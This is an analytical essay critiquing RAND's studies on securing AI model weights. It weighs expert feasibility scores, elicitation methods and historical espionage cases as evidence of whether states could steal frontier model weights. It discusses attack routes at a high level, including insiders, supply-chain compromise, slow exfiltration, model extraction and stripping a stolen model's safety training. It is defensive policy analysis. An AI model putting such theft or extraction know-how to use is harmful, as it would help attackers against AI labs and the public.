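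These slips would not change anyone's view of whether states can steal weights, but the counts of state-only vectors depend on an unusual use of the word "feasible". Any vector that scores above 1 counts as "likely feasible", even if it would fail 70% of the time. Even for the most capable states (OC5), only four of the nine state-only vectors score above 3, which means a better than 60% chance of success: getting an agent hired, evading physical access controls, armed break-ins and pressure through an organisation that has leverage over the company.

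That low threshold suits RAND's purpose, because a defender should not ignore an attack that works one time in four. RAND placed each defence at the lowest security level where the matching attackers scored above 1 for the attack it guards against, so a score of 2 had the same effect as a score of 5. The experts only had to be right about which attacks belong above the 20% line, and RAND then adjusted the levels in further discussions. Much of the imprecision in the scores is therefore harmless to RAND's advice on defence, but it matters a good deal to anyone who wants to use them as evidence that a theft is likely.

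### From scores to the chance of a theft

The scores do not give the overall probability of theft, as an invented example shows. Suppose a thief must complete two independent steps to reach the weights, and each step has a score of 3, meaning a 40% to 60% chance of success. The chance of completing both is between 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% and 0.6 × 0.6 = 36%. If the thief has four such routes, also independent of one another, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁴, where p is the chance for one route. This is about 50% at the low end and 83% at the high end.

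The assumption of independence is doubtful, because the same security team usually watches every route into a company, and an alarm on one route puts it on guard on the others. If the four routes always succeeded or failed together, the chance would stay at 16–36%, the same as for one route. The two steps may also be linked, since a thief skilled enough for one is more likely to manage the other. If the steps always succeeded or failed together, a single route would have a 40–60% chance of success. The same four routes with the same scores can therefore make a theft unlikely or very likely, depending on facts that the table does not contain.

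Even multiplying the scores for the two steps may be a mistake, because Nevo and colleagues included in each score the attacker's ability to carry out any attacks that have to come first. The second step's score may therefore already reflect the difficulty of the first, and multiplying would count that difficulty twice.

High scores also leave an attack's overall chance of success uncertain. A score of 5 covers everything above 80%, so four independent steps that each score 5 could have a combined chance anywhere from 41% to nearly 100%. RAND notes that the number of attempts matters too. An operation with a 30% chance of success has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent tries. Repeated tries against one company would probably not be independent, because defenders learn from the failures they notice.

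To estimate the risk for a real lab, someone would need to know how many steps lie between the outside world and the weights, how the routes depend on one another, how often a state would try, and how far the lab's defences exceed SL1. They would also need to know the chance of copying terabytes of data out of the company unnoticed, which none of the 38 vectors specifically covers. The lab and the attacking state might each know some of this. Nevo and colleagues did not attempt the calculation or give any figure for the chance that a state could take a lab's weights. Their scores cannot support Gladstone's judgement that attempts to steal models would probably succeed.

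The scores do not support RAND's strongest statement either, which is that nobody can currently protect an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers. The scores are for companies with minimal security, so they cannot show that the best possible security would fail. The statement comes from the separate discussion of security levels, where RAND says it believes such a defence is not currently feasible "using off-the-shelf solutions and standard industry principles". The summary leaves out this qualification. The longer version is easier to defend, because it allows that a lab with custom-built hardware and government help could do better.

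### Where the experts disagreed

The team reported in general terms where the experts disagreed. The experts mostly agreed about conventional hacking, such as running malicious code or abusing stolen passwords. Their views varied widely on physical break-ins, attacks through suppliers, recruiting insiders, and unusual ways of reaching data and networks. Their answers also varied particularly widely on side-channel attacks and access to zero-days at scale. Most agreed that nobody knew how feasible attacks specific to AI systems were. As the work went on, they increasingly agreed that insiders were a serious danger.

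For every kind of attack, the experts agreed less about OC4 and OC5 than about the three lower grades of attacker. This is a problem for the warnings about states, which rely on those two columns. The scores don't show how much the experts disagreed. The 5 for social engineering at OC5 looks the same as the 5 for access to zero-days at scale, though the experts largely agreed on conventional hacking and had very different views about zero-days. A 3 for side-channel attacks might mean that most experts put the chance at about even, or that half thought a top state would nearly always succeed and half thought it nearly never would. A lab could reasonably spend money on the problem in either case, but in the second it should first try to find out which half is right.

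The experts disagreed even more about what it would take to stop a state. They largely agreed on the defences for SL1 and SL2, and their disagreements about SL3 concerned details. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from one extreme to the other. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, which would mean that a lab could protect its weights from China or Russia with measures a security-conscious company could adopt now. Others thought no system could ever present a significant hurdle to a top-priority operation by a leading state, in which case even the SL5 measures would not help much.

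RAND took a position between the two, that protection from the most capable states is impossible now but might be possible later. This may well be correct, but the experts did not converge on it, and averaging opinions doesn't help much when people disagree about how the world works.

The experts also disagreed about practical measures. Some were certain that weights cannot be secure unless a lab cuts the number of people with access, for example to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. Another proposal was to limit the rate at which data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered this extremely useful and hardly disruptive to normal work, while others thought it ineffective and very disruptive. The most controversial SL4 and SL5 measures were those that would do the most harm to productivity and company culture. Since 14 of the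 interviewees worked at the companies that would be affected, their interests may have influenced their estimates of what was necessary. People who sell security or specialise in threats from foreign spies have the opposite bias.

The experts overwhelmingly supported two recommendations. One was modern, well-run security foundations that let a company see and control what happens on its own systems. The other was confidential computing, which protects data while a computer is processing it but, according to the study, was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024. This agreement suggests that the study is a more reliable guide to what labs should do next than to what states can do.

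### Reasons the scores may be too low

Nevo and colleagues give several reasons to think their scores underestimate the threat. States probably have methods the experts had never heard of, and attackers will invent others. Published cases are also only a fraction of the attacks that take place, though outsiders can't see the information this claim depends on.

*Securing AI Model Weights* reports experts' estimates of an attack's chance of success rather than its price. The most interesting reason for this choice is that estimates based on the full price would make states look weaker than they are. Analysts often judge whether an attack is feasible by its price, and might say, for example, that a working attack on the Chrome browser costs $500,000 to buy or develop. That may be most of a criminal group's budget for an operation, but a state that already has the tool for other purposes can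 use it again at little extra cost. The argument is sound, although each use also risks exposing the tool, so a state will not use its best ones on every target. Estimating the chance of success avoids the pricing problem to some extent.

The RAND report lists no reasons why its scores might be too high, but its method suggests a few. The scores describe the most capable attacker in each grade and a weakly defended victim. They count partial progress as success, and the rule about contradictory evidence mostly eliminates low estimates. These choices are defensible for a security planner, who would rather prepare too much than too little, but together they raise the scores. When the question is whether a state could steal from a well-defended lab, they probably raise the scores by more than the omission of unknown methods lowers them. For a lab with defences close to SL1, the stronger concern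 is that unknown methods make the scores too low.

### How formal elicitation differs

Researchers in other fields have long had to estimate things they cannot measure, such as how often a reactor part will fail. They use expert elicitation, a procedure for drawing estimates from specialists. *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), by the mathematician Roger Cooke, describes one widely used form. Each expert gives a low, a middle and a high value for every quantity, with a 5% chance that the truth falls below the low value and a 5% chance that it falls above the high one. The researcher mixes in calibration questions, to which only the researcher knows the answers. Experts whose ranges are narrow and usually contain the true answer count for more in the final estimate.

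Calibration matters because experts are often overconfident and their status is a poor guide to their accuracy. Specialists dispute whether weighting experts by their calibration test results gives more accurate answers to new questions than a simple average. Even without weights, readers can use the test to judge whether the panel as a whole deserves trust.

M. Granger Morgan of Carnegie Mellon University reviewed expert elicitation in a 2014 article, *Use (and Abuse) of Expert Elicitation in Support of Decision Making for Public Policy*. He warned that words such as "likely" mean different probabilities to different people, and said researchers should develop and test their questions carefully. He also cautioned against automatically combining the judgements of experts who disagree, and thought elicitation should build on research rather than be a cheap replacement for it.

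RAND met some of these standards. It attached percentages to its scores, defined success and discussed the definitions with its experts. It recruited people from several professions and let them revise their answers. But it did not publish the individual estimates, the spread of opinion, the number of people behind each score, or any test of the experts' accuracy, all of which a reader would need to judge the result. It could have published the first three without identifying anyone. A table of the lowest, middle and highest estimates for each vector, with the number of people who gave one, would have added a few pages.

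Calibrating the experts would have been harder, but possible. According to AttackerKB, a crowdsourced database the study cites, attackers had exploited at least 186 of the software flaws discovered in 2022. An interviewer could have asked experts to estimate that number, or how often hired testers manage to take over a company's network. Such questions would have tested the experts on ordinary hacking, where they already agreed, but revealed less about their judgment of secret state operations, for which any known answers are mostly classified. A government could test officials with security clearances on those operations, but a public study couldn't.

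Nevo and colleagues acknowledge the limits of their study. They call the security levels "a rough tool for calibrating" the relation between defences and results, present the scores as a way for companies to compare their own threat assessments with those of other experts, and describe the whole study as a first step. This is a fair reply to the criticism above when the scores are used for planning. A company that had never thought about bribery learns from the table that informed people consider it a serious risk, and it doesn't need to know whether the true figure is 65% or 85%. The reply is weaker for a policymaker who wants to know whether to expect a theft, because the scores are easily mistaken for the likelihood of one, which they don't measure.

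### RAND's 2026 study

RAND had a chance to improve the method in its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, the know-how behind AI progress. Nevo and Bradley, who worked on the 2024 study, also worked on this one. The team gathered estimates from 20 participants, ten in person at a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten remotely. It also interviewed eight experts for 45 minutes each.

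The procedure was more formal in several ways. Participants received definitions and rating sheets two weeks before the workshop, so the team had written estimates before participants could influence one another. Interviewers followed a standard protocol, and the team sorted the notes and transcripts with a published list of codes. Participants also rated how well defences would work, which the 2024 scores had left out. The team compared the two ratings to get "gap scores", and used these to find security levels that were too weak or too strong. The gap scores come closer than the 2024 scores to measuring whether an attacker would beat a defended company.

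The ratings became cruder. According to the methods chapter, participants answered each question about feasibility or defence on a binary scale, in effect yes or no, and the team converted the combined answers to a scale from 1 to 5. A later chapter says that experts rated feasibility from 1 to 5 and that the assessment followed the 2024 methodology. RAND doesn't reconcile the two descriptions. If the conversion used the share of participants who answered yes, which seems the most natural reading, the scores no longer mean what they did in 2024. Suppose every participant thought an attack had a 55% chance of success and therefore called it feasible. The attack would score 3 on the 2024 scale but 5 under this conversion.

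This may explain a difference between the two studies. In 2024, tampering with code that a company builds into its own software had a score of 1 for amateurs. In 2026, attacks through the software supply chain "scored highly across all capability levels", including amateurs. The threat may have grown, since AI development depends on a great deal of open-source code. Other possible reasons are that know-how is easier to steal than weights and that the experts were different people. But a yes-or-no question could produce the same change by itself. An expert might answer that amateurs can carry out such attacks, because some have, and still think that any one amateur has a small chance of succeeding against any one company.

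Readers can't find out which explanation is right, because the later study doesn't include the scores. RAND refers readers to an appendix for the full results, but that appendix covers only dividing secrets among separate teams, and the study's list of tables includes no table of scores. The team also reports no calibration questions. Readers can therefore check less in this study than in the earlier one, which published its 190 numbers.

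Its list of attack vectors is also hard to compare with the old one. RAND counts 44 vectors and describes 38 as inherited from the 2024 framework and six as new, but the 38 differ from the old list. Password guessing, model distillation (training a copy on the original's outputs) and access to zero-days at scale no longer have their own entries. Seduction now has one, as do leaks through AI coding assistants, and RAND doesn't mark either as new although neither had an entry in 2024. It's a pity that zero-days at scale lost its entry, because it was one of the two vectors on which the 2024 experts disagreed most.

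In the 2026 study, some participants with a background in traditional cybersecurity doubted that expensive physical protection, such as soundproofing and shielding against electronic eavesdropping, was necessary or worth the money. Participants from the intelligence community mostly considered it essential against states. The intelligence participants may know what states do, or they may be used to guarding secrets whatever the expense, and outsiders can't easily tell which. Either way, the average answer to such questions depends on whom the researchers invite. Three of the 20 participants specialised in human intelligence attacks, and a panel with ten such specialists would probably have given spying higher scores, even if spies' abilities were the same.

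## Past operations used as analogies

Besides drawing on expert opinion, Nevo and colleagues collected cases of past attacks and listed them in Appendix A of their study beside the attack vectors they illustrate. The cases run from Soviet eavesdropping in the 1940s to a backdoor discovered in a common Linux tool in 2024. In their summary, they say that "hundreds of real-world examples" demonstrate that the vectors are feasible.

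No state copied the weights of a leading AI model in any of these cases. They serve as analogies because if spies could get into Google or an Iranian nuclear plant, they could presumably get into an AI lab. The strength of that reasoning depends on what the spies wanted, how well the victim was guarding it, and whether it resembled a file of several terabytes.

### One success is enough

RAND's team looked for evidence that attackers had successfully used each suggested attack vector against a real digital system. One success was enough to list the vector. The team also listed some vectors without public evidence. Most were AI-specific attacks that a majority of the commenting experts thought new but likely, and a few were advanced techniques that several experts said states had used in secret.

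Where the RAND team found no direct case, it offered a similar one. For model extraction, for instance, it cites COMP128-1, an algorithm that early mobile phones used to identify themselves to the network. An attacker could work out a phone's secret key by querying the algorithm repeatedly. That key was only 128 bits long, and RAND concedes that the number of weights in a model could make extraction hard to carry out unnoticed.

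Like the experts' scores, this approach suits a defender's checklist, but a vector would have stayed on the list however many attempts to use it had failed.

### What the appendix contains

Appendix A has roughly 170 bulleted entries, and some cases appear more than once. Stuxnet, the attack on Iran's nuclear programme, and the 2020 SolarWinds breach each have three entries. The total reaches "hundreds" only if one separately counts cases grouped in a single entry, such as a catalogue of dozens of security incidents among Amazon's cloud customers.

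The first entry under each of the 38 vectors is a convenient sample because any reader can look up the same entries. Sixteen of them are statistics (57% of employees write passwords on sticky notes), software flaws, research demonstrations, tools or, in one case, a Chinese law that requires people to report zero-days to the state. The other 22 refer to actual operations, which the table sorts by attacker and aim.

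| Aim | State | Company, criminals or hackers | Attacker not identified | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying information | 9 | 2 | 2 | 13 |
| Disruption, ransom or seizure | 4 | 1 | 0 | 5 |
| Something else, or not stated | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 13 | 5 | 4 | 22 |

Ten of the 22 operations targeted governments or their staff, seven targeted companies or industrial sites, and five had many victims or none that RAND specifies. Two of the classifications are debatable. Huawei, which the US Justice Department accused of stealing American trade secrets, counts here as a company. The hackers in *The Cuckoo's Egg*, a book about a 1980s break-in, count as independent although they sold what they found to the KGB.

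States were responsible for more than half of the operations in the sample, and they usually sought information. None of the nine state operations to copy information targeted a company. Six targeted governments or their staff, and RAND does not name particular victims for the other three. The sample is small and somewhat unfair to RAND, because better parallels appear further down the lists, including Operation Aurora and several other cases worth comparing in detail with a theft of weights.

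### Six operations compared with a theft of weights

**Operation Aurora** is the closest match in its choice of victim. In January 2010 Google announced that some of its intellectual property had been stolen in an attack originating in China, which had also targeted at least twenty other large companies. RAND describes Aurora as a targeted phishing campaign that compromised trade secrets. The attackers also used a zero-day vulnerability in Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and at some companies they went on to access the servers that held source code. McAfee, a security firm that studied the attack, reported that such servers often had little protection of their own.

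A state wanting weights might well follow the same route, from an employee's computer to an internal server, but two differences favour the lab. First, source code is small and engineers copy it every day, so a thief using an engineer's account looks much like the engineer, whereas hardly anyone at a lab needs to copy the full weights. Second, Google was not expecting a state to attack it in this way, and it redesigned much of its internal security afterwards. Aurora is therefore good evidence of how a state's attack affects a technology company taken by surprise, but weaker evidence about one that has prepared.

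**SolarWinds** is the best example of patience and scale. Nevo described the operation in a long podcast interview, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Hackers, probably working for Russia's foreign intelligence service, slipped a backdoor into updates of a widely used network management product. Some 18,000 organisations installed it. The hackers then picked more than 200 of them, including Microsoft, Cisco and several US government departments, and directed each intrusion by hand. They copied emails, documents and certificates for about 14 months before anyone caught them, and outsiders still do not fully know what they took.

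Over fourteen months, a thief could copy two terabytes of weights at less than half a megabit per second, roughly a tenth of what a high-definition video stream uses, so the size of the weights is a smaller obstacle than it seems. The victims included a security company and the Pentagon, so carelessness doesn't explain the case. But emails and documents are stored throughout an organisation and leave it constantly. Two terabytes leaving the few servers that hold the weights would be easier to spot, if the lab was looking.

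**The 2022 LastPass breach** looks closer in technique to a theft of weights than anything else in the appendix. LastPass stores its customers' passwords. The attackers found an engineer's home computer with a media program that was missing a security update more than two years old, installed software that recorded his keystrokes, and used his password to reach the company's most sensitive material. They then copied backups of customers' encrypted password vaults from cloud storage. A thief who wanted weights would also target a large stored file and someone authorized to open it.

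According to the company, only four of its engineers had access to the keys the attackers needed, well below the low tens that some of RAND's experts wanted for access to weights. Its defences were otherwise poor, since it let one of those engineers work from a badly maintained personal machine. Nobody has publicly shown that a state was behind the attack. If the attackers succeeded without state resources, the comparison is more worrying for the labs, but it adds little to the evidence about what only states can do.

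**Operation Triangulation** shows that a well-equipped attacker can get into the devices of people who work in security. The victims were employees of Kaspersky, a Russian security company, which disclosed the attack in June 2023. The attackers used four zero-days to put spyware on the employees' iPhones through invisible messages, without the owners clicking on anything. The spyware could record sound and collect photographs and locations. Kaspersky did not name a culprit. Russia's security service blamed the United States but gave no public proof.

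The case supports RAND's point that even companies that strongly prioritise security have such weaknesses. But phones do not hold weights, so the attackers would have gained conversations, and perhaps material for blackmail or a way to steal a password, with most of the work of stealing weights still ahead of them. The earliest traces of the spyware dated from 2019, so it had gone unnoticed for about four years when Kaspersky spotted odd traffic leaving several phones on its office Wi-Fi. A theft of weights would involve far more data.

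**Stuxnet** is probably the most famous case in the appendix, and one of the least similar to weight theft. The Daily Herald's *Documents offer glimpse of U.S. cyber black ops* (2013), a reprint of a Washington Post story, describes it as a worm reportedly developed by the United States and Israel that destroyed Iranian nuclear centrifuges in 2009 and 2010. It used at least four zero-days. RAND also relies on a 2019 Yahoo News report that the attackers set up several front companies to get one mechanic into the Natanz enrichment plant, where he allegedly introduced the worm on a USB device.

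Iran had guarded the site and disconnected the plant's control systems from the internet, so the attack supports RAND's view that isolation does not stop a state that is determined enough. But the attackers wanted to break machinery, which meant getting a program of about half a megabyte in, whereas someone stealing weights has to get several million times as much data out. RAND's other cases of attacks on isolated networks are more relevant here, because their purpose was often spying. One is Agent.btz, malware that American analysts found in 2008, which had reached two classified US networks, SIPRNet and JWICS (Chesney 2011, *Uncertain Rules of Engagement in Cyberspace*). RAND also cites a survey by the security company ESET of 17 sets of malware built to reach isolated networks, all suspected to be the work of states. Data usually left such networks on USB drives. The more exotic channels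 that researchers have demonstrated, such as ultrasound from a computer's speaker, are far too slow for terabytes.

**Human spies** take up the last part of the appendix. The case most like a lab employee stealing from her employer is that of Hanjuan Jin, a software engineer at Motorola. RAND says only that she was accused of sending confidential materials to China, and lists her under candidate placement, in which a state trains someone to get hired. Customs officers stopped Jin at a Chicago airport in 2007, on her way to Beijing with more than a thousand Motorola documents. In 2012 a judge convicted her of stealing trade secrets but acquitted her of economic espionage, because prosecutors had not proved that she meant to benefit the Chinese government. She had been at the company for years. The case shows that an engineer could leave with the company's secrets and be caught by a chance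 airport search rather than by Motorola's security, but it does not show that a state placed her there.

The better-documented spies in RAND's report mostly worked against governments. Ana Montes passed American intelligence to Cuba for well over a decade, despite vetting and building security that a lab would find hard to match. She did it largely by memorising documents at work and typing them up at home. A spy at a lab could steal a model's architecture this way, but not its weights. To steal those, an insider would have to move a very large file or give access to someone who could.

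### The two leaks of leading models

The only actual cases of leaked weights in RAND's study involve Meta and Mistral models. In February 2023 Meta offered its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for access. About a week later someone posted a link to download them on 4chan, an anonymous message board. The Mistral model appeared online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said that an over-enthusiastic employee of a customer with early access had leaked a compressed version of an old model.

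Neither leak was a state operation or involved breaking into the developer. In both cases, the company had given the weights to outsiders, and one of the recipients passed them on. A lab can prevent this kind of leak by not giving out its weights, although RAND notes that some customers run models on their own premises. Meta's leak is also some evidence against the idea that terabytes of data are naturally hard to steal, but it is limited because the LLaMA files came to a few hundred gigabytes and Meta was deliberately sending them to people.

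### Missing failures and missing successes

The cases give good reason to believe that a state could get close to the weights of a lab with ordinary defences. They are much weaker evidence of how often it would succeed, because estimating that requires a base rate, the share of all comparable attempts that succeeded. Appendix A contains only successes because the team searched for successes.

Known thefts don't show how often such attempts succeed, because failed attempts rarely make the news. A company that blocks an intruder may not know who it was and has little reason to announce it. Suppose the public record held 20 cases of a state stealing closely guarded data from a well-defended company. The success rate would be 80% if states had tried 25 times and 1% if they had tried 2,000 times, and the 20 cases are compatible with either rate or anything in between.

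Undetected successes are missing too, which makes the rate look too low. If there were nine hidden thefts for each of the 20 known ones, the rate in the second case would rise from 1% to 10%. Nevo and colleagues emphasize this problem. Many of the national security experts they spoke to said that the vast majority of the sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. Some independent evidence supports this. Evidence of the attack on Iran first emerged in 2010, and The Hindu attributed its exposure to a technological error. Documents leaked in 2013 by Edward Snowden, a former contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA), showed that American agencies had carried out 231 offensive cyber operations in 2011, almost none of which were public knowledge.

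RAND's other argument for hidden successes is weaker. RAND states that most advanced state-backed groups persist for years before discovery, and cites its earlier study *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). But that study concerns how long software flaws stay secret, not how long intruders stay in a network. An attacker can use a flaw that has been secret for five years and be caught in a week. The security firm Mandiant reported a median of ten days between break-in and discovery for intrusions it investigated in 2023. That figure is also a poor guide to how long spies go unnoticed, because it includes ransomware gangs, who reveal themselves to their victims, and leaves out intruders whom nobody has found. Cases such as SolarWinds and Triangulation support RAND's claim better than the study it cites.

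In the podcast, Nevo gave something like a rate for insider theft. He doubted that the head of any lab had 50 employees whom he could be 98% sure would not steal the weights. Even if 50 such employees had full access, the chance that none would steal would be 0.98 to the 50th power, or a little over a third. That calculation assumes the 50 decide independently, and the 98% is a guess about how confident an employer can be, not an observed frequency. More than four million Americans held security clearances in the late 2010s. A 2% rate of betrayal would have meant over 80,000 spies, but prosecutors charge only a handful in a typical year. The comparison is imperfect because many spies go uncaught, foreign services approach only some of the people with clearances, and Nevo had in mind employees whom someone might be bribing or blackmailing. Even so, 2% looks high for the average employee, though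 his advice to cut the number of people with access does not depend on that figure.

### RAND's figures on the scale of state effort

One reply to the objection that failed operations are missing is that a state can keep trying after failed attempts. RAND supports this with four figures for the money and people behind state hacking, but they are less certain than they appear in its list.

The first analogy is the 231 American operations that RAND calls "cyber operations". RAND's source, the Washington Post, called them "offensive". The Post's story quotes a presidential directive of October 2012 that defines offensive operations as those meant "to manipulate, disrupt, deny, degrade, or destroy" information or computers. Officials treated breaking in to copy data as a separate activity, which they called exploitation. The directive came a year after the operations, but an NSA definition from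 1997, published by the National Security Archive, makes nearly the same distinction. The newspaper used the term more loosely, at one point counting the recruitment of intelligence sources among the CIA's offensive operations. The most likely reading is still that the 231 were mostly sabotage and interference, so the figure is little help in estimating how often the United States stole data.

According to the same story, a $652 million NSA project called GENIE had "implants", or hidden software and hardware that gave the agency control, on 68,975 machines in 2011, up from 21,252 in 2008. Implants could copy stored data and spread to connected networks. RAND mentions the plan to expand to millions of implants, but not that the project, with a staff of 1,870, made full use of only 8,448 of the machines, about one in eight. In 2011, the leading cyber power could therefore get into far more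 computers than it had people to exploit, and it planned to remove that limit with an automated system. A frontier lab would be among the first targets anyway, as nearly three-quarters of the 231 operations were against top-priority targets.

RAND does not show how it calculated the figure for China. It writes that Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, "implied" that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Semafor's *Chinese hackers outnumber FBI agents by at least 50 to 1* quotes his testimony to a House subcommittee on 27 April 2023, in which he said that if all the FBI's cyber agents and intelligence analysts worked only on China, Chinese hackers would still outnumber the bureau's cyber personnel "by at least 50 to 1". To get 175,000 from that ratio, RAND must have assumed a cyber staff of 3,500, but it gives no source for that number. Wray's wording also doesn't make clear which staff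 to count. With 1,000 agents and analysts, the same ratio would yield 50,000 hackers.

Wray also did not say whether by hackers he meant military units, intelligence officers, contractors, or criminals whom the state tolerates. He had a reason to choose a striking comparison, since he was asking for money. The FBI wanted 192 more cyber positions in the next budget, according to The Record's *China’s hackers outnumber FBI cyber staff ‘at least 50 to 1’*. The word "implied" is accurate, but anyone who repeats the 175,000 figure without it will present a line from a budget hearing as an intelligence estimate.

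RAND's remaining figures have similar weaknesses. RAND says that the US Defense Department "allocated" at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, but its source is a March 2019 article about a budget request. Its estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million, or 10% to 20% of its military budget, comes from a BBC interview with a defector. These weaknesses don't undermine the general point that several states put thousands of people and large sums into hacking, but they make the figures too unreliable for calculating how many attempts a lab should expect.

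### Whether a thief can use what it steals

Scholars of espionage have long argued that stealing a technology is easier than using it. Jon Lindsay, a political scientist, applied this argument to Chinese hacking in *The Impact of China on Cybersecurity* (2015). Spies may collect enormous amounts of data, but someone then has to find the useful part, understand it and fit it into an organisation that works differently from the one it came from. Lindsay thought people who counted stolen files were overstating what China gained.

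In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that modern weapons have become so complex that blueprints are no longer enough to build them. Much of the knowledge is tacit, gained by engineers and suppliers through experience, so hackers cannot download it. Before the First World War, Germany could match Britain's newest battleships within a few years, whereas China, after years of espionage against American aircraft programmes, still struggled to match the F-22 with its own fighter, especially its engines.

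This is not a strong reason to worry less about the theft of weights, because weights are closer to a finished product than to blueprints. Running a stolen model takes computers and some software, while building an aircraft from a stolen design takes alloys, factories and test pilots. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the other things a thief needs were "fairly small potatoes" compared with producing the weights. A thief could also remove the safety training by training the model a little further.

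The LLaMA leak supports his view. Within days, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on their own laptops without Meta's help. However, Meta had published the architecture and the code for running the model, which someone who stole a secret model would lack. Appendix A also gives a precedent involving states. A Chinese hacking group obtained an NSA attack tool that exploited a flaw known as EpMe. The group got the tool to work without needing the NSA's know-how and used it for years before anyone outside noticed.

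Lindsay's and the Gillis' objection still has some force for a state that wants to build its own next model, which takes know-how more than weights. Nevo's low estimate of the cost of running a stolen model also assumes access to suitable processors, and American export controls limit China's supply of the best ones. That would hardly hinder a team using a stolen model for a few hacking operations, but it would matter a good deal to a government that wanted to offer the model to a whole economy. When Rodriguez asked whether weights lose their value once a better model comes out, Nevo made a similar distinction. He said a better model mattered for economic competition, though he thought a thief might still gain years, but it made little difference to someone who wanted to do "something terrible" with a dangerous model.

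The recurring nuclear comparison in the 2024 warnings mixes up these ambitions. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner describes how the physicist Leo Szilard persuaded Enrico Fermi in 1940 not to publish his measurements on graphite. German scientists, who had got the measurement wrong, turned to heavy water instead, which set back their reactor project. This episode concerns know-how, so it supports guarding research results more than guarding weights. Gladstone's plan for the State Department compares the possible effect of advanced AI on global security to the arrival of nuclear weapons. That comparison concerns the stakes and provides no evidence about how easy theft would be.

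The Manhattan Project's own losses are more instructive. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and Soviet scientists copied the design for their first test in 1949. The historian David Holloway estimated that espionage saved them one to two years. They still had to build reactors and produce plutonium, which is the point Lindsay and the Gillis make. But a thief with a model's weights and enough chips would have no equivalent wait. Fuchs had passed the security checks of a wartime military programme with fences, censored mail and armed guards, and he was not the only spy at Los Alamos.

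## Non-public evidence and the absence of known thefts

Klaus Fuchs confessed in 1950 to passing bomb secrets from Los Alamos to the Soviet Union, but the public did not learn until the 1990s that Theodore Hall, a younger physicist, had done the same. The FBI had identified Hall around 1950 from Soviet cables that American codebreakers had partly deciphered. Prosecutors never charged him, and a trial would have risked exposing the codebreaking. Good evidence of a major theft stayed secret for more than forty years. In places, RAND and Gladstone both ask readers to accept that something similar may be true of AI.

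### How much of RAND's list depends on secret cases

Nevo and colleagues at RAND included most attack vectors because they had found public cases or, for several attacks on AI systems, because experts thought them new but likely. They also included "a small number" of advanced vectors because several experts said states had used them in unpublished cases.

RAND does not mark which attack vectors it included on non-public evidence, so an exact count is impossible, but most can be ruled out. For all but about five of the 38 vectors, Appendix A gives at least one publicly reported real-world case, though some are only alleged. Four of the remaining five are attacks on AI systems, such as working out a model's weights from its answers, and RAND probably included those as new but likely. The fifth is breaking into hardware built to resist tampering. RAND describes techniques for this, such as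 freezing memory chips with liquid nitrogen to recover encryption keys, but names no operation that used them.

A few other vectors have public examples that fit badly. RAND's example of access that a company's own leaders secretly approve is an FBI wiretap tool that agents used with court authorisation. So the rule probably determined whether between one and six vectors were included, and dropping them would barely change the list.

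Secret testimony may have mattered more for the scores. Nevo and colleagues write that even some senior security experts are unaware of certain state tools or presume they cannot work. When one of those experts disagreed with an official who said he had seen such a tool in use, the team had to decide whom to believe. It disregarded estimates that existing evidence directly contradicted, but did not say whether unpublished testimony counted as such evidence. If it did, a few people with security clearances could have overruled the others on the vectors where public evidence is scarcest. The "multiple experts" behind an unpublished case might also be two officials who had read the same classified report.

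RAND occasionally reports a claim from a single unnamed person. For example, one expert said that classified networks that are supposed to be isolated had unintended communication with the internet about 300 times a year. Readers cannot tell whether this means 300 times on each network, which would be nearly once a day, or 300 times across all of them, which might be quite rare.

### What hidden attacks can show

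The national security experts said that the vast majority of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. Nevo and colleagues conclude from this that an analysis based on detected operations would systematically underestimate how feasible and frequent advanced attacks are.

They are right that the public record understates at least the frequency of attacks. But the testimony does not show by how much, because a "vast majority" could mean 80% or 99%. The true number of attacks would be five times the public count if 80% stay secret, and a hundred times if 99% do.

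The experts were also describing attacks they knew about, which somebody in government had either detected or carried out. American officials know about American operations, almost all of which the United States keeps secret. An official who had worked on a hundred intrusions into foreign networks could truthfully say that hardly any had become public, but this would reveal little about how often foreign spies steal from American companies. RAND does not say whose attacks the experts had in mind. Their testimony also cannot cover attacks that no government has noticed, which are perhaps the ones a company should worry about most.

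RAND's own research on zero-days gives the argument some independent support, although it concerns flaws rather than intruders. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart found that the flaws they studied took an average of 6.9 years to become public. According to The Intercept (2017), a quarter lasted less than 18 months and another quarter lasted a decade or longer. Severe flaws did not become public sooner than minor ones.

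The long lives of secret flaws matter because a company usually looks for intruders by searching its records for known methods of attack. This search will miss a thief who used a secret flaw. The company may find the thief only when someone publishes the flaw, and only if it has kept its old records. A theft from 2023 could therefore go undiscovered until the end of the decade.

How long to wait depends on which figures are right. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate*, a commentary on the study, called the study's dataset "small and potentially idiosyncratic". Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds* quoted Brown of Exodus, a company that supplies zero-days to government customers. In his experience, zero-days lasted closer to one year on average and three at most. If he is right, companies have already had a fair chance to discover most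 break-ins from 2023 that relied on a secret flaw.

### The objection that nobody can check

Jerry Brito and Tate Watkins worked at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University. In *Loving the Cyber Bomb?* (2011), they accepted that networks faced real risks from criminals and hostile states. They objected to predictions of catastrophe that lacked publicly verifiable evidence, which people in Washington were using to argue for more federal spending and for regulation of private networks.

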